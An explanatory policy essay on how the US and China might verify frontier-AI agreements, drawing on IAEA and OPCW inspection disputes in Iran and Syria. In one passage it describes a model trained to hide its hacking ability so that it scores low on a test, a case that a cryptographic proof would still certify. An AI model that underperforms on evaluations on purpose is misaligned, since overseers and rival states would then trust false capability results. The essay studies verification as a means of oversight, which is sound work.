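On 24 November 2026, twelve authors from the United States, China and Europe published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) with the Safe AI Forum, which works on international cooperation on AI safety. The paper examines how policy goals can become "concrete, checkable claims". For example, the goal "no dangerous model goes on sale" is too vague to check, but it could be replaced with the checkable claim that "the model with this fingerprint scored below 30% on this test before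 release".

The paper discusses three approaches to checking such claims, which it calls oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. A neutral testing body seems to belong to the first, a zero-knowledge proof to the second, and a jointly guarded data centre to the third. Shih and colleagues describe the approaches as complementary, so they do not present proofs as a replacement for oversight. They also say that some mechanisms are more mature than others, and that finding arrangements both countries can accept will take further research, testing and discussion with governments and industry.

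They also consider how the two countries could advance "mutually trusted R&D" on these mechanisms. Two of them, Saad Siddiqui and Sören Mindermann, also worked on the study by Bucknall and colleagues that found verification suitable for joint research by rivals. In March, Siddiqui discussed the subject in an interview with Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (2026), which called for AI research institutions and national laboratories in different countries to work together.

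Joint research matters because a state is more likely to trust a machine that its own engineers have tried to break. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, Amodo reports that Lucid Computing, an American start-up, has fitted racks of H100 servers with verification devices for a government-funded team to attack. The team controls the test plan and publishes the failures as well as the successes. Amodo builds such devices itself, so it has an interest in promoting them. American and Chinese teams could attack a shared design in the same way without needing access to either country's frontier models.

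### What the neutral body would still have to do

Suppose researchers solve the problems of speed and security. A proof could then show that a particular test, run on a particular model, gave a particular score. The testing body would lose some of its work and keep the rest:

| Task | What the technology could do | What people would still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the test | Keep the questions secret | Decide which dangers matter and write the tasks |
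| Identifying the model | Match the tested version to the one on sale | Look for models the developer never declared |
| Scoring | Apply the agreed rule without error | Write the rule and investigate odd results |
| Reaching a verdict | Compare the score with the threshold | Set the threshold |
| Securing the test | Sign the result and detect some tampering | Inspect the chips and guard the site |

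*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction. Even if states can verify that a model scored below an agreed level, they need a separate analysis to find out whether that level keeps people safe. The paper outlines six independent ways to check compliance, three of which depend on people: whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence work. According to the paper, states will probably be able to get around the technical checks until research has progressed substantially.

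A proof could also make a misleading result look more certain than it is. If A's developer has trained a model to hide its hacking ability, the model will get a low score, and the proof will correctly confirm that score. Liang and colleagues warn against reading their certificate as a broader guarantee of safety. Skilled testers might notice something strange in a transcript and change their approach, but a sealed program would run as written.

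Cryptography and sealed hardware therefore seem unlikely to replace the neutral tester entirely, but they could plausibly replace the people who handle the model. This would help with staffing. In the earlier example, a rule against nationals of A and B left only 20 of 100 specialists. The rule matters much less if nobody on the team can see the model. All 100 could then help write the test software, and specialists from each country could search the code for traps left by the other side.

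## What happens when a state refuses a test or rejects a finding

A cryptographic proof can show B that a test ran correctly, but only if A's developer runs the test. If A turns the testers away, or lets them in and then rejects their findings, the body can do little except tell other states. Critics of international inspection therefore argue that a neutral body would fail exactly when rivals needed it. Their argument has three premises:

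- A violator can obstruct inspectors, so they never get the evidence.
- A powerful state can shield itself or an ally from the consequences.
- A finding does not compel anyone to act.

If all of these are true, the body would mostly clear states that nobody suspected. The IAEA and the OPCW have both dealt with states that resisted them, with mixed results:

| Case | Finding | Time taken | Vote (for, against, abstaining) | What followed |
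|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran's secret enrichment | Iran had broken its safeguards agreement | About 3.5 years from public exposure to referral | 27–3–5, February 2006 | UN sanctions, then the 2015 nuclear deal |
| A building in Syria that Israel bombed | Very likely an undeclared reactor | 45 months from the strike to referral | 17–6–11, June 2011 | No action by the Security Council |
| Attacks in Syria in March 2017 | The Syrian air force used sarin and chlorine | Three years to the finding, four to the penalty | 87–15–34, April 2021 | Syria lost its OPCW voting rights |
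| The Douma attack in Syria | Probable use of chlorine; later, Syrian responsibility | 11 months, then 57 months | None on the finding | A long dispute over leaked documents |
| Uranium at undeclared Iranian sites | Iran had not explained it | About six years, then 15 months to referral | 23–3–8, September 2026 | A Security Council meeting in October |

### Inspectors shut out of Syria and Iran

In September 2007 Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour, in eastern Syria. The United States later said it was a nuclear reactor that North Korea had helped to build. Syria cleared the ruins, put up a new building and let IAEA inspectors visit once, in June 2008. Their samples contained particles of processed uranium that Syria had never declared. Syria refused further visits to the site and said the particles came from Israeli missiles, which the agency thought unlikely. In May 2011 the IAEA concluded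 from the samples, satellite images and other states' intelligence that the building had very likely been a reactor.

Syria's obstruction delayed the IAEA's finding by about three years and made it less certain, but did not prevent it. The IAEA could also have demanded a special inspection, which would have made Syria either open the site or refuse outright, but it never used that power.

Iran has shut inspectors out more completely. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions, because it had failed to explain the uranium at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety. In July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency, according to what the Iranian news site Tabnak presents as the IAEA's report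 of November 2026.

Iran and the International Atomic Energy Agency agreed on new inspection procedures in September 2025. On 20 November the agency's Board voted 19 to 3, with 12 abstentions, to demand that Iran provide information and access without delay, Radio Farda reported. Iran told the agency the same day that the September agreement was over.

Another war began in February 2026. In June, IAEA head Rafael Grossi expected an interim deal between the United States and Iran to let his inspectors return, but Tehran said they would return only after a final deal, according to AP's *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026). By November the inspectors had visited only the Bushehr power plant. They cannot account for 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60%. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* says this is enough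 for ten nuclear weapons if Iran enriches it further.

Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) reports that Iran blames its supposed non-compliance on the American and Israeli attacks. The attacks cannot explain the June 2025 finding, which came before them. They better explain the loss of access, since bombed buildings are dangerous and Iran might fear that inspections would help its enemies choose targets. But News' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026) reports that Grossi told the Security Council in October that Iran was also withholding access to facilities the attacks had not damaged.

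Iran now says the IAEA must condemn the strikes on its nuclear sites before it can ask to see them, according to Republic World's *Iran Sets Condition For IAEA Nuclear Inspections* (2026). In the text Tabnak published, Grossi said that any armed attack on peaceful nuclear facilities violates international law, but Iran evidently wants him to name the attackers. An AI testing body could face the same demand if one state sabotaged a rival's data centre, and the rival might then shut out the testers for something they had not done.

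The IAEA concluded in its November report that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material. As Tabnak pointed out, this does not prove that Iran did. An AI testing body would need a similar "not verified" result for models it could not examine, because reporting such a model as below the threshold would reward the state for refusing the test.

### Chemical weapons that Syria hid for 12 years

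Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared 26 sites. By 2014 the OPCW had verified the destruction of the declared stockpile, but President Bashar al-Assad continued to use chemical weapons, as Homeland Security News Wire's *Chemical Security Is National Security* recounts.

Assad's government could hide chemical weapons, but the OPCW never confirmed that it had declared them all. In December 2023 a UN official told the Security Council that the OPCW still could not consider Syria's declaration accurate and complete, according to the United Nations' *Security Council, in Briefing, Told ‘Gaps, Inconsistencies and Discrepancies’ Persist*. The OPCW's experts had just resumed consultations in Damascus after a gap of more than two and a half years, caused partly by Syria's refusal to give one of them a visa.

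The OPCW could confirm its doubts only after Assad fell in December 2024 and the new government opened sites that the old one had never declared. In May 2026 the OPCW announced the discovery of dozens of chemical bombs and rockets, AP (2026) reports. Its teams had verified the destruction of 42 bombs by August, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. The OPCW suspects that more than 100 other sites were involved.

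### Russia's protection of Syria and of itself

In 2015 the UN Security Council set up an investigation to identify who was carrying out chemical attacks in Syria. After investigators blamed Syrian forces for several of them, Russia vetoed the renewal of their mandate in 2017. Western states then turned to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), where no member has a veto. In June 2018 its members voted 82 to 24 to let the OPCW assign blame itself.

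In April 2020, the OPCW's new investigation team found Syria responsible for the March 2017 chemical attacks. A year later, Syria became the first member to lose its voting rights, which it regained in July 2026. Russia could block UN sanctions on its ally but not the finding or the suspension, though the suspension was a mild penalty for gassing people.

In 2024 the United States determined that Russian forces had used chemical weapons in Ukraine. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reports that the OPCW did not open an investigation because it considered the evidence "insufficiently substantiated". OPCW teams later confirmed that samples from the Ukrainian front contained a riot-control agent, which the convention bans in warfare, but they had no mandate to say who had used it.

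### Why no state has requested a challenge inspection

The United States could have demanded a challenge inspection of a suspicious Russian site under the Chemical Weapons Convention, but no state requested one in the convention's first 28 years, up to 2025. The 2026 discoveries in Syria came after the new government let inspectors in voluntarily, without a challenge inspection. That year, Andersson Sundén and colleagues still cited states' reluctance to use the procedure.

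The OPCW's voting rules make a challenge inspection hard to block. It goes ahead unless three quarters of the Executive Council (31 of its 41 members) vote within 12 hours to stop it. The test-ban treaty instead requires members to vote for an inspection before it can begin.

States probably hold back because requesting an inspection is risky. The requesting state must openly accuse another government and may have to reveal secret intelligence. The inspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice and can wait up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive before letting them into the site. A competent violator could use those five days to move a small stock of chemicals. If the inspectors then found nothing, the result would embarrass the accuser and appear to clear the accused, who could retaliate by requesting an inspection of one of the accuser's military bases.

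States also have gentler options, such as asking questions in private. In Syria, they relied on fact-finding missions instead. The longer states go without using the procedure, the more hostile the first request will seem.

A state that suspected its rival of hiding an AI model would have the same worries, and five days would be far too long because the developer could move the weights to another site within hours.

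### The leaked documents about Douma

On 7 April 2018 an attack killed 43 people in the rebel-held town of Douma, near Damascus. The United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian targets a week later, before OPCW inspectors had reached the site. In March 2019 the inspectors reported reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon. Their mandate did not allow them to identify the attacker.

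From May 2019, leaked OPCW documents suggested that some staff disagreed. In one, the inspector Ian Henderson argued that the two gas cylinders were more probably placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft. In another, a second inspector complained that a draft of the interim report misrepresented the evidence. Minutes of a 2018 meeting recorded toxicologists' doubts that the victims' symptoms fitted chlorine. Russia and Syria said that rebels had staged the attack and that the OPCW had suppressed the proof. José Bustani, the OPCW's first head, called on it to hear the dissenting inspectors.

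The OPCW replied that Henderson had not belonged to the fact-finding team and had not seen all its evidence. His supporters pointed out that he had examined the cylinders in Douma himself. The OPCW said the second inspector had left before the team did most of its analysis. It also said three outside experts had studied the cylinders separately. In January 2023 another OPCW team considered and rejected the theory that the attack had been staged, and concluded that a Syrian military helicopter had dropped the cylinders. After Assad fell, medics who had treated victims told reporters that his government had pressed them to deny the attack.

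The OPCW's conclusion has much better support than the staging theory, but the organisation made the dispute worse by leaving its staff's disagreements out of the published report, which gave Russia something to expose. An AI body's reports should record dissent from the start, as test-ban inspectors are allowed to do. This matters even more if a report states only whether a model crossed a threshold, because a leaked objection might then be the only detail anyone outside the body saw.

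### When states ignore a finding

The two Iranian referrals show how much the effect of a referral depends on the great powers. In 2006 Russia and China voted to report Iran, and that December the Security Council imposed sanctions unanimously. In 2026 they voted against reporting Iran and joined it in a statement that the referral "lacks a legal basis", according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the resolution "an exercise in futility" in AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026). Iran was also enriching uranium in defiance of the agency in 2006, so the difference between the two referrals was mostly political.

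States can also ignore a reassuring finding. The United States left the 2015 Iran nuclear deal in 2018, even though the IAEA was reporting that Iran complied with it. President Trump's administration wanted wider limits, including on missiles, so no inspection report could have satisfied it.

Akash Wasil, who studies AI and national security, draws three lessons from such cases in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (2024). International inspectors can give states valuable information. Enforcement still depends on governments and becomes difficult when tension rises. Compliance also varies over time. He still thinks AI agreements can be useful, because they need to last only until researchers learn to control advanced AI. He suggests an agreement might give researchers 10, 30 or 50 years. Even ten could be optimistic, since the United States left the Iran deal about two years after it took effect.

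In June 2025, during the bombing of Iran, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage wrote *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*. He favours such an agency and thinks chip supply chains would be easier to monitor than nuclear ones. But he points out that hardly anyone disputed the IAEA's main conclusions about Iran, and war still broke out. An agency may therefore be necessary to prevent a crisis, but not sufficient.

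Brundage also describes a "last mile" problem. Inspectors could see that Iran was enriching uranium, but not whether it had decided to build a bomb, and the United States and Israel apparently disagreed about that. An AI agency might likewise track the ten largest data centres but miss a company that had quietly switched off an important safety feature. Testing models would help with part of this by measuring what a model can do, but it would not reveal what a government meant to do with it.

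### Which replies hold between equals

Defenders of a neutral body argue that its findings give other states grounds to act, as they did with Iran after 2006, when sanctions led to negotiations. Findings would be less effective against the United States or China, because either could veto UN sanctions on itself and few countries can afford to cut off trade with it. The pressure would have to come mainly from the other rival, which could stop observing its own limits.

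New START, the last nuclear treaty between Washington and Moscow, offers a precedent for a state refusing inspections. Russia halted them in August 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty the following February, and the United States then revoked Russian inspectors' visas. Both states said they would keep to the treaty's limits on warheads and missiles, which expired in February 2026. They could still watch each other's missile bases by satellite, but neither could watch an unreleased AI model that way, so restraint might not last as long once AI testing stopped.

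A finding can also give grounds for a military attack, not only sanctions. Israel attacked Iran the day after the Board's vote in June 2025. Israel probably did not need the vote to decide to attack, but a state that saw the attack follow the vote may be more reluctant to let testers in.

Another reply is that obstruction is itself evidence of cheating, though its strength depends on how often honest states refuse. Suppose B thinks there is a 50% chance that A is honest, and a cheating A would refuse a test 80% of the time. If an honest A would refuse only 10% of the time, a refusal lowers B's estimate to 11%. If an honest A would refuse 60% of the time to protect its secrets, the estimate falls only to 43%. A short list of permitted reasons for refusal would make each refusal more informative, because honest states would refuse less often. The agreement could also treat a refused test as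 an "above" verdict, so that A could not gain time by arguing.

Automatic triggers, such as those that Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose for unusual computing activity, would allow an inspection to start without one state accusing another. Suppose state A has 200 large data centres, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm in any month. The body would make about 24 unnecessary visits a year, which would be expensive but would also make a visit seem less like an accusation. Automatic triggers would work fairly well between equals, because neither state would have to find allies or reveal intelligence to start an inspection.

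But A could still refuse to let the testers in, and an automatic penalty could still fail. The 2015 Iran deal included a "snapback", which would restore UN sanctions unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so no permanent member could veto their return. Britain, France and Germany triggered it in August 2025, but Russia and China deny that the sanctions are back in force. The snapback also left enforcement of the sanctions open to a veto. In September 2026 Russia and China vetoed the panel of experts that was to monitor them, by which time the sanctions committee had no chair, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026).

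### Delay when models improve within months

A delay in detecting cheating can make it worthwhile. In the earlier calculations, each state chose only once whether to restrain itself, and a state that valued racing ahead of a restrained rival at 4 always raced. Suppose instead that A and B choose again every month. Mutual restraint is worth 3 a month to each state, and racing ahead is worth 4 a month until the rival finds out. After that both race, which is worth 1 a month to each.

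Over two years, A earns 72 through restraint. If it takes *d* months to catch A cheating, A earns 4*d* + (24 − *d*), or 24 + 3*d*, so it earns more by cheating if *d* is more than 16. If only the next year matters, because the winner of the race may be clear by then, A earns more by cheating if *d* is more than eight. The fastest finding in the table, on the use of chlorine in Douma, took 11 months.

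Delay also reduces the value of a finding. The bombs that Syria hid were still dangerous after 12 years, so inspectors did some good by finding them late. But an AI model that alarms B today may be no more capable than a published model in a year or two, and a verdict on it would then be of little use.

In Iran and Syria, delay mainly helped the government that kept inspectors out. Making the test a condition of sale would mean that delay hurt the side refusing it, but only for models meant for the market, not for a model a company uses only to speed up its own research. Brundage thinks some dangerous changes could happen within hours, minutes or even seconds, and a rival state might learn of one only when the other's next model turned out much better than expected.
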